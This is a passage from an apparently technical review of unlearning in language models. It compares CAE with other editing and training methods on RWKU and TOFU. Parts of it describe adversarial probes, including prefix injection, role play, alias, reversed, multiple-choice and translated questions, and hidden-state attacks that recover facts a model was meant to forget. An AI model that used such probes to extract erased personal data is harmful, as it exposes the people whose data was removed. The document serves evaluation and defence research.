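| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 22.5 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| Rejection tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 14.8 | 31.3 | 58.2 |
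| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 31.9 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 75.4 | 36.8 | 74.8 | 69.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 79.5 | 58.5 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 | 19.8 | 64.7 | 72.4 |

On Llama 3, CAE lowered the forget score from 79.6 to 15.9 and the neighbour score from 90.7 to 72.2, so the model lost about a fifth of what it could previously answer about related subjects. Of the four editors, those that caused more forgetting also lowered the neighbour score more, on both models.

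The joint update did little damage to general abilities. On Llama 3.1, the percentage scores for knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and factual recall each changed by only 0.1 points, but on Llama 3, reasoning fell from 42.3 to 38.7 and factual recall from 53.5 to 52.1. The membership test was also favourable, as prediction error rose from 226.7 to 275.0 on passages about the person and stayed at about 230 on unrelated passages. NPO raised the error on passages about the person slightly more, to 278.9, but it also raised the error on unrelated passages to 263.2.

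CAE also worked on a different model family. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered the average forget score for ten people from 48.0 to 18.0 and the neighbour score from 44.1 to 39.1. Qwen's forget score started lower than Llama 3's because the benchmark's questions were chosen to suit Llama 3.

### Is CAE's balance the best?

In-context unlearning has a lower forget score than CAE on both models, and so does rejection tuning on Llama 3.1, although Han and colleagues claim that CAE outperforms prompt-based, training-based and other editing methods. Both in-context unlearning and rejection tuning do much more damage to the neighbours than CAE does. For individual people on Llama 3.1, the other three editors have higher average neighbour performance than CAE, although Han and colleagues credit CAE with the highest.

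The claim that CAE has the best balance is easier to defend, but it depends on weighting forgetting and preservation equally. On Llama 3, CAE lowers the forget score by 10.7 points more than MEMIT does, but it also loses 4.2 more points on the neighbours. If the neighbour score counted twice as much as forgetting, EMMET would lead on Llama 3 with 76.9 points to CAE's 76.2, and gradient ascent would lead on Llama 3.1 with 71.4 to CAE's 69.9.

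Even with equal weights, CAE leads NPO on Llama 3.1 by only 0.7 points, and that lead depends on how the three types of probe are averaged. Han and colleagues use a plain average for CAE, but their figures for most training methods on Llama 3 match an average weighted by the number of questions, in which adversarial probes count for more than half. Weighting both methods' Llama 3.1 results by RWKU's question counts gives forget scores of 22.5 for CAE and 22.4 for NPO, and NPO then has the better balance, 71.8 to 71.1.

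A separate test on ten people included stronger versions of NPO. These use *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs the model's hidden states during training so that it learns to forget despite the disturbance. One version also adds a KL penalty on retained material. The balances here are calculated from the forget and neighbour scores.

| Method | Llama 3: forget ↓ | Neighbours ↑ | Balance ↑ | Llama 3.1: forget ↓ | Neighbours ↑ | Balance ↑ |
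|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 66.2 | 72.0 | 52.9 |
| Adversarial NPO | 15.5 | 63.4 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Adversarial NPO with KL penalty | 19.5 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 20.7 | 63.0 | 71.2 |
| MEMIT | 25.0 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 29.4 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| CAE | 12.9 | 53.5 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 48.1 | 67.8 |

Both versions of adversarial NPO have a better balance than CAE on both models. CAE also reduces the neighbour scores more than adversarial training does, although Han and colleagues criticise adversarial training for reducing them. Their "Mean", which puts CAE ahead of all of these methods on Llama 3.1, isn't a useful guide because it combines percentages with a fluency score of about 700 and can exceed 100.

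CAE's advantage over training is clearer when resources are limited. *LoRA* trains small low-rank matrices added to fixed weights, which takes much less memory than training the whole model. In the 100-person test on Llama 3, the best balance any training method reached with LoRA was 62.0, compared with 78.1 for CAE. Han and colleagues also say that CAE needs at most about 100 prompts per person, while training methods on RWKU need at least 300 examples.

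### TOFU's invented authors

On TOFU, Han and colleagues removed 20 invented authors from Llama-2-7B-Chat, one at a time, using 20 examples for each. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of five numbers: one minus the probability of the true answer, one minus the ROUGE score, and the scores on retained questions, real authors and world facts.

| Method | True answer ↓ | ROUGE ↓ | Retained questions ↑ | Combined ↑ |
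|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.031 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.660 |
| Gradient difference | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.700 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.745 |
| NPO with retained data | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.679 |
| MEMIT | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| EMMET | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.630 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.662 |
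| CAE | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.724 |

Preference optimisation ranks first, but it mainly changes the text the model generates. The refusals share almost no words with the reference answer, yet the model still assigns the true answer a probability of 0.35. CAE lowers that probability to 0.15 and loses no more of the retained questions than the other editors do.

Han and colleagues report a model utility of about 0.63 for each editor, but the formula that reproduces their figures for the training methods gives about 0.69. CAE therefore keeps somewhat more general knowledge than the published figure suggests.

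A model can get a high combined score without resembling one that never saw the authors. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses a similar harmonic mean of model utility, answer probability and ROUGE. On Llama-3.2-1B, with two authors to forget, the model retrained without them scores 0.655, while the paper's own method scores at least 0.800. The retrained model loses points because it can still guess some answers and reuse words from the questions, so it gives true answers a probability of 0.17 and has a ROUGE score of 0.41. A method can therefore raise its score by forgetting more than retraining would.

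Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did not test any editors, and neither did Li, Zhang and colleagues in their 2026 experiments on forget sets, so their results don't provide an independent check on CAE. Li, Zhang and colleagues did find the familiar trade-off with training methods. With MAGE's questions and gradient difference on Llama-2, RWKU's forget score fell from 67.8 to 48.6, but the neighbour score also fell, from 69.0 to 58.4.

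### What does the consistency term contribute?

Han and colleagues varied the weight of the consistency term, $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$, over a twentyfold range. The table averages their results by type of probe.

| Weight | Forget ↓ | Neighbours ↑ | Balance ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| 0.10 | 14.8 | 55.1 | 70.1 |
| 0.15 | 14.9 | 57.6 | 71.4 |
| 0.20 | 14.6 | 56.4 | 70.9 |

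The balance stays within 1.3 points as the weight changes and shows no trend. It varied by 2.3 points when Han and colleagues changed only the order of the prompts. They conclude that CAE is robust to the choice of weight. But the same result could mean that the consistency term hardly matters, or that even the smallest weight is enough for its full effect. Telling these explanations apart would require a run with the weight set to zero, which they do not report. Their "CAE w/o" results come from choosing prompts at random, not from removing the consistency term.

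MEMIT uses the same formula for the weight change as the missing run and also has no consistency term, but it would be a fair substitute only if it received the same prompts and the same refusal. Han and colleagues don't say which prompts they gave MEMIT, EMMET or AlphaEdit. MEMIT and the missing run may also differ in whether they use the term against essence drift.

CAE's results vary enough to make this comparison difficult. In tests with ten people on Llama 3, its balance was 70.3 in the comparison with other methods but 76.1 in the experiment on prompt selection. These figures differ by 5.8 points, while the lower one is only 1.5 points above MEMIT's 68.8.

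The TOFU results are better evidence for the consistency term. MEMIT and CAE score almost the same on retained questions, but the true answers have a probability of 0.41 after MEMIT and 0.15 after CAE. If both editors used the same 20 examples per author, differences in the prompts could not explain this gap, though an untested difference, such as the term against essence drift, might still explain part of it.

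In another experiment, CAE read its key at the last token of the whole prompt instead of the last token of the name. The balance on Llama 3 fell only from 70.3 to 68.6, and the model forgot slightly more on direct questions. This is surprising if CAE works mainly by making updates agree at a shared key, because prompts such as "Jackie Chan was born in" and "Jackie Chan starred in" share a key only at the name. Perhaps a general enough refusal can spread even between different keys.

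### Why does AlphaEdit fall behind?

AlphaEdit was the best editor for removing listed facts from Llama-2 in *Editing as Unlearning*, but it causes the least forgetting of the four editors on RWKU. One possible reason is that it protects existing knowledge by changing a layer only along directions that keys from Wikipedia hardly use. Wikipedia has a lot of text about famous people, so what the model uses to recognise Jackie Chan may lie mostly in directions that AlphaEdit can't change.

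The formula shows how this could affect unlisted facts in particular. If AlphaEdit edits a single prompt with key $k$ and residual $r$, the output for another key $k'$ changes by

$$\Delta k' = \frac{k^\top P k'}{1 + k^\top P k}\,r,$$

where $P$ removes the protected directions. Take two prompts about the same person with keys $k = (3, 1, 0)$ and $k' = (3, 0, 1)$. They have a cosine of 0.9, but only because of the first entry. If AlphaEdit protects that direction, $k^\top P k = 1$ and $k^\top P k' = 0$. The edited prompt receives half of the residual and the other receives none. MEMIT with $C = \operatorname{diag}(9, 1, 1)$ would give them two thirds and one third. In this example, AlphaEdit removes exactly the part of the key that the two facts share.

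Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, state the underlying condition for a related training method. They divide each hidden state into a protected part and a part that the update can use, and show that the update can still change how the model handles inputs to be forgotten as long as the second part is not zero. However, their protected directions come from examples to be retained rather than from a general sample that may include the target.

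Results on other datasets partly fit this explanation. On TOFU, whose authors do not appear in Wikipedia, AlphaEdit does slightly better than MEMIT. In *Editing as Unlearning*, AlphaEdit used a much smaller sample to estimate the protected keys, which may have left more directions free. But in tests by Fang and colleagues, AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 3 carried over to most rephrased prompts, even though the facts concerned real subjects. However, those tests only compared probabilities, and passing them is easier than making the model stop giving the old answer. The model matters too, since AlphaEdit also left many listed facts in place on Llama 3.1.

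### Removing one person after another

Han and colleagues also removed five people from Llama 3 one after another, without restoring the model in between. The table gives each person's forget score, from 0 to 1, after each removal. They list the last two people only as "Warren" and "Christina", presumably the investor Warren Buffett and the singer Christina Aguilera.

| After removing | Stephen King | Bruce Lee | Jackie Chan | Warren | Christina |
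|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Stephen King | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Bruce Lee | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Jackie Chan | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Warren | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Christina | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Han and colleagues point out that once CAE has removed someone, later edits don't bring the facts back. But the edits also lowered the scores for people whom CAE had not yet targeted. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, and removing Jackie Chan lowered the score for Warren from 0.76 to 0.26. Someone who wanted to remove only the first three people would also have lost most of the model's knowledge about a fourth.

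The loss for Jackie Chan makes sense because he and Bruce Lee were both martial artists who made films in Hong Kong. That kind of similarity hardly explains what happened to Warren. General damage from repeated edits doesn't explain it either, because Christina's score barely moved at the same step. Warren's key may overlap with Jackie Chan's in a way that has little to do with the men's lives, or the earlier edits may have brought Warren close to a threshold. Removing Jackie Chan alone from a fresh model would help distinguish these possibilities.

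Using a refusal as the new answer could make such overlap more harmful than it is in ordinary editing. If an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris also affects another building, it will mainly change answers about that building's location. CAE optimizes for a state that produces a refusal on dozens of questions, so if part of that change reaches another person, it may suppress all of the model's knowledge about them. This is an inference from the method, and Han and colleagues did not measure it.

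Repeated removal is also a problem for training methods. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that their method stayed stable over four successive removals of news articles, while the strongest competing method collapsed.

### Facts that belong to two people

Some damage to neighbours is hard to avoid because facts often concern more than one entity. For example, the model's knowledge of both Jackie Chan and Chris Tucker includes the fact that they starred in *Rush Hour*. A rule for unlearning Chan has to specify whether the model should still know that Tucker was in the film, and whether it may still name his co-star.

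When an edit is made at Jackie Chan's name, what the model withholds depends on how the question is worded. The model may refuse to answer "Who starred with Jackie Chan in *Rush Hour*?" because the question contains the edited name, so the user learns nothing about Chris Tucker. But if the user asks who starred with Tucker, the model may still name Chan. Han and colleagues show such a refusal from a model edited with CAE. When they asked for Jackie Chan's co-stars in the "Three Brothers" films, it said that it could not verify the names. One of the correct answers was Sammo Hung, whose career the edit was not meant to affect.

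Shared facts also make forgetting itself harder. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) reports that unlearning became harder as the facts became more densely connected. In its experiments with invented contracts, forgetting a sales contract did more damage to the model's knowledge of other sales contracts than to its knowledge of employment contracts.

### Does the wording of a question matter more than its subject?

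RWKU chooses neighbours by their relationship to the target. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested whether these are really the facts most at risk. For ten well-known people, they compared three kinds of neighbour. If the target is J. K. Rowling, the examples are:

- *domain neighbours*, who have the same profession, such as Mark Twain;
- *entity neighbours*, who have a close connection to her, such as Emma Watson;
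- *syntactic neighbours*, which are questions worded like those in the forget set, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" if the forget set asks when Rowling was born.

To find questions with similar wording, they replaced the names with placeholders and computed

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1', s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|, |s_2'|)},$$

where $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions and $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, it takes two changes to turn "When was X born?" into "Where was X born?". The longer question has 17 characters, so the similarity is $1 - 2/17$, or about 0.88.

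Chang and Lee applied gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and rejection tuning to Llama 3 8B, adjusting each method to produce a similar level of forgetting. Of the three groups of neighbours, performance fell most on the syntactic neighbours and by about the same amount on the domain and entity neighbours. It fell further still on questions that were similar in both wording and subject. Among the syntactic neighbours, it mostly fell more on questions about companies, products and creative works than on questions about people, although all the targets were people. Performance also fell most on syntactic neighbours in TOFU.

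Chang and Lee conclude that wording may matter more than subject, but questions that differ only in the name usually also ask for the same relation. Unlearning Rowling's date of birth may damage the model's ability to give dates of birth in general, however the question is worded. When Chang and Lee rephrased the questions, the syntactic neighbours still lost more, which suggests that shared meaning explains part of the effect.

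Some later work supports the idea that wording matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on texts worded like the forgotten ones restored the forgotten information better than training on texts worded like the test questions. An experiment in *GONE* (2026) suggests that close connections between entities matter less than one might expect. Its method trains on neighbours from a knowledge graph to preserve knowledge about them. Replacing 80 per cent of these neighbours with distant, randomly chosen entities changed the score for preserved knowledge only slightly, from 0.882 to 0.894.

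The choice of neighbours also affects how well training prevents damage. When Chang and Lee added retained questions to the training, syntactic neighbours gave the best protection for other questions with similar wording. Their average advantage over the other two sets was 14.7 percentage points with ordinary training on the retained questions and 7.35 points with a penalty on changed predictions. Training on syntactic neighbours also protected domain and entity neighbours about as well as training on those neighbours themselves. Subject matter still has some influence. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced MAGE's related questions with general Wikipedia material, RWKU's neighbour score fell from 58.4 to 56.4 with gradient difference and from 61.6 to 60.3 with KL minimisation.

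None of these experiments used an editor, where wording could have a different effect. In an editor, only words before the name can affect the key, such as "When was" in "When was Jackie Chan born?", and two such questions about different people may overlap more. CAE builds its prompts from templates, so it could damage similarly worded questions about people unconnected to the target. RWKU's neighbour set would miss much of that damage.

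An editor could include such questions in MEMIT's existing formula by adding their keys to the preserved keys $K_r$ and giving them more weight than the general sample from Wikipedia. For a fact shared by two people, this would work only if the question to preserve had a different key from the questions to forget.

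## Which rephrasings still bring the facts back?

The wording of a question also affects whether an edited model still reveals what it should have forgotten. CAE computes its update from a few dozen prompts about Jackie Chan, but a user can change the words around his name, use another form of the name, ask which actor starred in a film, offer a list of possible answers or switch to French.

The overlap between a prompt's key and the edited keys should predict which of these changes bring the facts back. If the overlap is close to 1 and the model still answers, the refusal is too weak for that kind of question.

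### RWKU's scores by type of question

Han and colleagues report a separate RWKU score, from 0 to 1, for each type of question. The table shows their figures for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of the original score that remains after CAE, because the starting scores differ widely.

| What changes | Type of question | Before | MEMIT ↓ | CAE ↓ | Left after CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
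| Nothing | Simple question | 0.718 | 0.159 | 0.092 | 13% |
| Sentence | Affirmative phrase after the question | 0.797 | 0.439 | 0.160 | 20% |
| | Command before the question (prefix injection) | 0.757 | 0.325 | 0.276 | 36% |
| | Role play | 0.524 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 14% |
| | Background hint | 0.750 | 0.475 | 0.109 | 15% |
| | Worked example | 0.708 | 0.150 | 0.014 | 2% |
| Name | Synonyms and aliases | 0.590 | 0.246 | 0.068 | 12% |
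| Direction | Reversed question | 0.880 | 0.475 | 0.296 | 34% |
| Answer format | Fill in the blank | 0.668 | 0.283 | 0.122 | 18% |
| | Multiple choice | 0.759 | 0.818 | 0.300 | 40% |
| Language | Translated question | 0.456 | 0.361 | 0.230 | 50% |

The labels of the two models are probably swapped in these results. For fill-in-the-blank probes before unlearning, Han and colleagues list 0.668 for Llama 3 and 0.867 for Llama 3.1, but in their ten-person test Llama 3 scored 85.6 out of 100 and Llama 3.1 scored 63.9. The average adversarial scores of all four editors show the same reversal. Swapped labels would not affect comparisons between question types, and the figures here keep the published labels.

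The close match with the ten-person test also suggests that these scores come from only ten people. RWKU has about four adversarial probes of each type per person, so each score would be based on about 40 questions. A score near 0.25 would have a standard error of roughly 0.07, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

### Other words around the name

A command before a question can change the key at the name, but an affirmative phrase at the end cannot, because it comes after the name. The phrase should therefore leave the edit at the name intact, and the command should bring back more facts. After CAE, 36 per cent of the original score remains with the command and 20 per cent with the phrase. The score is higher with the command in seven of the eight combinations of editor and model, all except MEMIT on Llama 3.

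Overlap doesn't explain everything, though. MEMIT leaves 55 per cent of the original score on prompts with the affirmative phrase, against 22 per cent on simple questions, even though the phrase cannot affect the key at the name. The two types of prompt may cover different facts, but it is also plausible that the phrase makes the model less likely to refuse at the end of the prompt, after the edit has taken effect at "Chan".

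Hints and worked examples probably also add text before the question, but CAE holds up well against them. A worked example about Jackie Chan may mention his name more than once, and the edit acts at every mention.

Ordinary rewording is a milder test. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the 40 factual questions that they had made Llama-2-7B forget. The ROUGE-1 score on these questions was higher for every method that had left the model usable:

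| Method | Original questions ↓ | Reworded questions ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Rewording the questions cancelled almost all of GRACE's small effect, bringing the score back close to the 0.82 that the unedited model scored on the dataset, as expected from the limited radius of GRACE's edits. WISE lost about a third of its effect and AlphaEdit less than a tenth. ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero on the reworded questions, but only because they had broken the model.

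AlphaEdit's good result concerns facts it had edited. On RWKU, the model still scored 0.566 on simple questions after AlphaEdit was applied. An editor can therefore work well on new wordings of a listed fact and still leave most of the model's knowledge of the entity intact.

A model can also score low on reworded questions without having forgotten anything. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with 40 questions about invented contracts, GRACE scored 1.00 on the original questions and 0.22 on the reworded ones. GRACE had evidently removed nothing, so the fine-tuned model must have learned to answer only particular wordings. RWKU largely avoids this problem because it gives a starting score for each type of question.

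### Another form of the name

An alias or a rephrased name produces a different key, so it should weaken the edit more than extra context does. Yan and colleagues tested this on 400 facts from CounterFact, editing one fact at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable one.

On Llama-2-7B, ROME succeeded on 100 per cent of the original prompts. Rephrasing the subject's name lowered its success rate by 39 percentage points, shuffling the name's tokens lowered it by 87 points, and adding 512 tokens of unrelated text lowered it by about 10 points. MEMIT was less sensitive to these changes, with falls of about 26, 69 and 7 points.

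Added context did the least harm, as expected from the overlaps. ROME still succeeded on 61 per cent of the rephrased names, even though the key similarity for these names was mostly below 0.4, so the new value must often be strong enough to work at a low overlap. Yan and colleagues also found that the value vectors ROME writes are much longer than those they replace.

A stronger edit reaches more rephrasings, but it reaches other subjects as well. In the simplified model with a single attention layer, let $g$ be the log-odds by which the model prefers the old answer to the new one, and let $G$ be the change in these log-odds that the edit causes at its own key. A prompt with overlap $s$ then switches to the new answer if

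$$sG > g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{g}{G}.$$

If the old answer is nine times as probable as the new one, $g$ is about 2.2. To change the answer for an alias with an overlap of 0.3, the edit needs a $G$ of at least 7.3. At that strength, it also changes the answer for any other subject with a higher overlap and an equally strong preference. Increasing $G$ lowers the required overlap for every subject, so an editor can separate aliases from other subjects only if the aliases have higher overlaps. They don't always, as the similarity between Michael Jordan's key and one for Kobe Bryant shows.

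On RWKU, changes to the name look less serious. Han and colleagues say that CAE does relatively badly when a question doesn't mention the person's name, as in synonym manipulation. Yet CAE's score on synonym manipulation is 0.068 on Llama 3, the second lowest of all the probe types. On Llama 3.1 it is 0.234, or 27 per cent of the original score, about twice the share left on simple questions. The criticism comes from individual cases, so it may be right about questions that avoid the name. Other synonym probes may keep the name and replace different words, which would change the key little.

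Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that changing how the same text is tokenised can also expose edited or unlearned facts.

### Bringing the keys of different names together

REP, the adapter that moves the keys of rephrased names towards the edited key, addresses this weakness. Yan and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The table gives percentages on CounterFact without and with REP, for forms of the name that the adapter did not see in training.

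| Model | Editor | Rephrased names ↑ | Shuffled names ↑ | Related facts intact ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 62.6 → 75.5 | 13.7 → 28.7 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| | EMMET | 60.9 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 42.5 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 71.8 → 84.8 | 14.3 → 41.6 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
| | EMMET | 73.5 → 90.2 | 16.4 → 58.7 | 92.5 → 89.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 62.7 → 75.6 | 18.1 → 65.4 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
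| | EMMET | 70.5 → 89.2 | 30.0 → 87.1 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

REP helps on all three models, but the loss of related facts varies. Yan and colleagues put it at under 1.6 points, which is roughly accurate for Llama 2. On Qwen2, EMMET lost 16.1 points and MEMIT lost 8.5. REP had less room to improve results with added context, because the editing methods already handled it fairly well.

REP can also weaken the original edit, although Yan and colleagues say it leaves the success rate unaffected. On zsRE with Mistral, success on the original prompts fell from 97.2 to 93.1 per cent for ROME and from 95.9 to 90.2 per cent for EMMET. For MEMIT on Llama 2, REP raised success on unseen rephrased names only slightly, from 54.5 to 56.2 per cent.

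In all of these tests, the edit replaced one answer with another. A refusal might spread to rephrased names more easily, because the model doesn't have to produce a specific new fact, but the REP paper did not test this.

### Questions whose answer is the name

If a question describes Jackie Chan and asks who he is, the edit should have little effect, because the prompt never uses his name.

This prediction is wrong for CAE, which lowered the score on reversed questions from 0.880 to 0.296. MEMIT lowered it to 0.475. AlphaEdit came closest to the prediction, with a score of 0.843.

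General damage to the models could explain much of CAE's result. In the ten-person test, CAE also lowered the two models' neighbour scores by between 33 and 39 per cent, and reversed questions, like neighbour questions, start from something other than the person. But the score on reversed questions fell by 66 per cent on one model and 72 per cent on the other, so something else probably contributes.

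A detailed description may put the early layers in a state similar to the one his name produces, so that the keys overlap after all. The edit could also interfere while the model is writing the answer, since the model processes the first part of the name once it has written it. Measuring the keys for reversed questions would help distinguish these explanations.

### Multiple choice

Adding a list of options after the question doesn't change the key at the name, so the edit should apply in full. But multiple choice has the highest score after CAE, at 0.300. With MEMIT, the multiple-choice score rose from 0.759 to 0.818, although on Llama 3.1 it fell from 0.811 to 0.540.

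The options in a multiple-choice question may make a refusal less likely, because "Unknown" is not normally one of them. They also make the task easier, since the model only has to recognise the right answer. Changing the model's answer to an open question does not necessarily stop it from recognising the right answer in a list.

If each multiple-choice question has four options, a model that picks at random scores 0.25. MEMIT's score of 0.818 is too high to be explained by guessing. CAE reduced the model's advantage over guessing from 0.509 to 0.050, about 10 per cent of the original. By this measure, CAE does about as well on multiple choice as on simple questions. However, a mixture of refusals and correct answers could produce the same score, so someone would have to read the replies to tell whether the model was guessing.

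ROUGE can also count a refusal as a leak. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the question is which nickname Jackie Chan acquired while working on a building site in Australia, and the correct answer is "Jackie". After CAE, the model replied that it had no information about a person named Jackie acquiring a nickname there. ROUGE-L recall would give this refusal the maximum score because it contains the reference answer. After MEMIT, the model invented a nickname, which would score zero.

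### Another language

Jackie Chan's name stays the same in French, German and Spanish, but the words before it change. The keys should partly overlap, much as they do when the context changes in English, so some of the edit should carry over to those languages.

CAE reduced the score on translated questions from 0.456 to 0.230, leaving half of the original score, more than for any other type of question. The other editors did worse. MEMIT left 79 per cent of the score, and EMMET raised it slightly, to 0.461. On Llama 3.1, CAE left 38 per cent, again the most for any type of question.

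This fits the idea of partial overlap, but the later layers could also be responsible. CAE looks for a state that produces a refusal on its own prompts, and the examples Han and colleagues give are all in English. The same state may have less effect on the later layers when the model answers in another language.

The weakness may not apply to every low-rank method. Ju and colleagues train their update instead of computing it with a formula, and they report stable behaviour across prompt variations, including other languages and formats.

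### Adding the rewordings to the forget set

A developer who knows about these weaknesses can add the same kinds of prompt to the forget set. CAE may already do this to some extent. Han and colleagues' abstract lists adversarial paraphrases among CAE's prompts, but their description of the method mentions only templates filled with Wikidata facts and paraphrases of those filled templates. It is therefore unclear whether CAE's forget set already included prompts like RWKU's adversarial probes.

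The effect of adding a prompt to an edit should depend on the prompt's key. A multiple-choice question that begins with Jackie Chan's name adds no new key. The search only has to find a residual that still makes the model refuse when it sees a list of options. A reversed question adds a new key, such as that of a film title, and so puts other knowledge at risk.

Prompts also help most against the forms they cover. On Llama 2, REP helped much less with shuffled names that its adapter had not seen in training. With EMMET on Qwen2, the success rates were nearly equal, at 88.4 per cent for shuffled names used in training and 87.1 per cent for new ones. REP also did the most damage to related facts in that combination.

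Training methods face a similar trade-off. Han and colleagues compare NPO with and without latent adversarial training, which needs no extra prompts. The results below are for ten people on Llama 3.

| Method | Adversarial probes ↓ | Neighbours ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| Adversarial NPO | 12.0 | 63.4 |
| NPO with retained data | 42.9 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial NPO with retained data | 16.5 | 70.5 |
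| CAE | 19.1 | 53.5 |

Adversarial training cut the score on adversarial probes by more than half, but it also lowered the score on the neighbours by 11.7 points, or by 6.0 when training also included retained data. Both versions did better than CAE on both measures.

Baser and colleagues found the same trade-off for editors. Adding the variants they had discovered to the update reduced the leaks but changed more of the neighbouring knowledge. A useful test for CAE would be to build the update with all but one type of adversarial prompt, then question the model with the omitted type.

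## Is the knowledge removed, or only the answer?

Rephrasing a question is only one way to look for a forgotten fact. Someone with a copy of the model can also read its hidden states, examine its weights or train it further. To say that a model has forgotten Jackie Chan can therefore mean at least three things:

- The model doesn't state facts about him, however a user asks.
- Nobody can read the facts from the model's hidden states.
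- The facts don't return after further training.

RWKU's questions test only whether the model states the facts. Its membership test uses the probabilities that the model assigns to text, so it doesn't examine the model's internals either.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. In *behavioural suppression*, the model stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts. In *representation-level attenuation*, the knowledge is also weaker in the hidden states. In *true forgetting*, the model behaves like one trained without the data. They survey mainly training methods, along with some localised editing, and conclude that none of these methods achieves true forgetting.

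A model that has truly forgotten a fact should relearn it no faster than a model that never saw it would learn it. Relearning alone does not show that the knowledge remained, because the second model would also learn the fact if trained on a text that states it.

### What a refusal can show

When the target is "Unknown", an editor searches for a change that makes this answer probable. CAE's refusal loss does not include the original answer, which becomes less probable only because probabilities add up to 1.

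Suppose a model gives three possible completions of "Jackie Chan was born in" the scores 6 for "Hong Kong", 3 for "Beijing" and 0 for "Unknown". Their probabilities are proportional to $e^6$, $e^3$ and $e^0$, so "Hong Kong" has a probability of 95 per cent. If an edit raises the score of "Unknown" to 12, the probability of "Hong Kong" falls to 0.25 per cent. The model now refuses to answer, but "Hong Kong" is still 20 times as probable as "Beijing", so its preference between the real answers hasn't changed.

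An edit may well change the other scores too, but the loss doesn't require this. A refusal target can therefore support the claim that the model doesn't state the fact, but by itself it doesn't support the other two claims. This may also be why some edited models still choose the right answer from a list. ZeroUnlearn is stricter because it makes a layer's new output perpendicular to the old one, but other layers can still supply the fact.

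An edit also cannot change the hidden states below the layers it edits. If MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, everything the earlier layers compute at "Chan" stays the same, including the activity of any entity cells there.

### When a changed answer is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the knowledge is still in the weights. If a publisher objects that a chatbot reproduces a novel, the harm lies in the chatbot's output. Shankar and colleagues accept behavioural suppression as a sufficient defence here, but they ask for representation-level attenuation for personal data and true forgetting for hazardous knowledge.

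The answer to this question also depends on what access people have to the model. Users of a hosted chatbot see only its replies, not its hidden states, and can train the model only if the provider allows it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can read the hidden states and train the model.

The standard Shankar and colleagues set for personal data seems too low by their own account. They list relearning among the attacks a defence must withstand, but describe attenuation as only making such attacks harder. Someone who asks a company to erase their address may reasonably expect more than attenuation.

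### Reading deleted facts from inside the model

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, considered model editing the most promising way to delete sensitive facts, but showed that facts often survived it. They used ROME and MEMIT to try to delete facts from GPT-J one at a time. They chose 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE that GPT-J answered correctly in a single token.

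Their threat model gives the attacker a budget of $B$ guesses. An attack on fact $i$ succeeds if the true answer $y_i$ is anywhere in the attacker's list of candidates $C_i$, so the success rate over $N$ facts is

$$\text{success at } B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i], \qquad |C_i| = B.$$

Patil and colleagues give three reasons for allowing an attacker several guesses. The attacker may be able to check them one by one, as with passwords. The attacker may also act on all of them at once, for example by sending harassing emails to every candidate address. And people who ask for their email address to be deleted would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of 20 guesses.

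They considered attackers who can read the model's hidden states and attackers who can only send it rephrased questions. The table gives attack success rates (%) for 20 guesses. For hidden states, it shows the better of two attacks.

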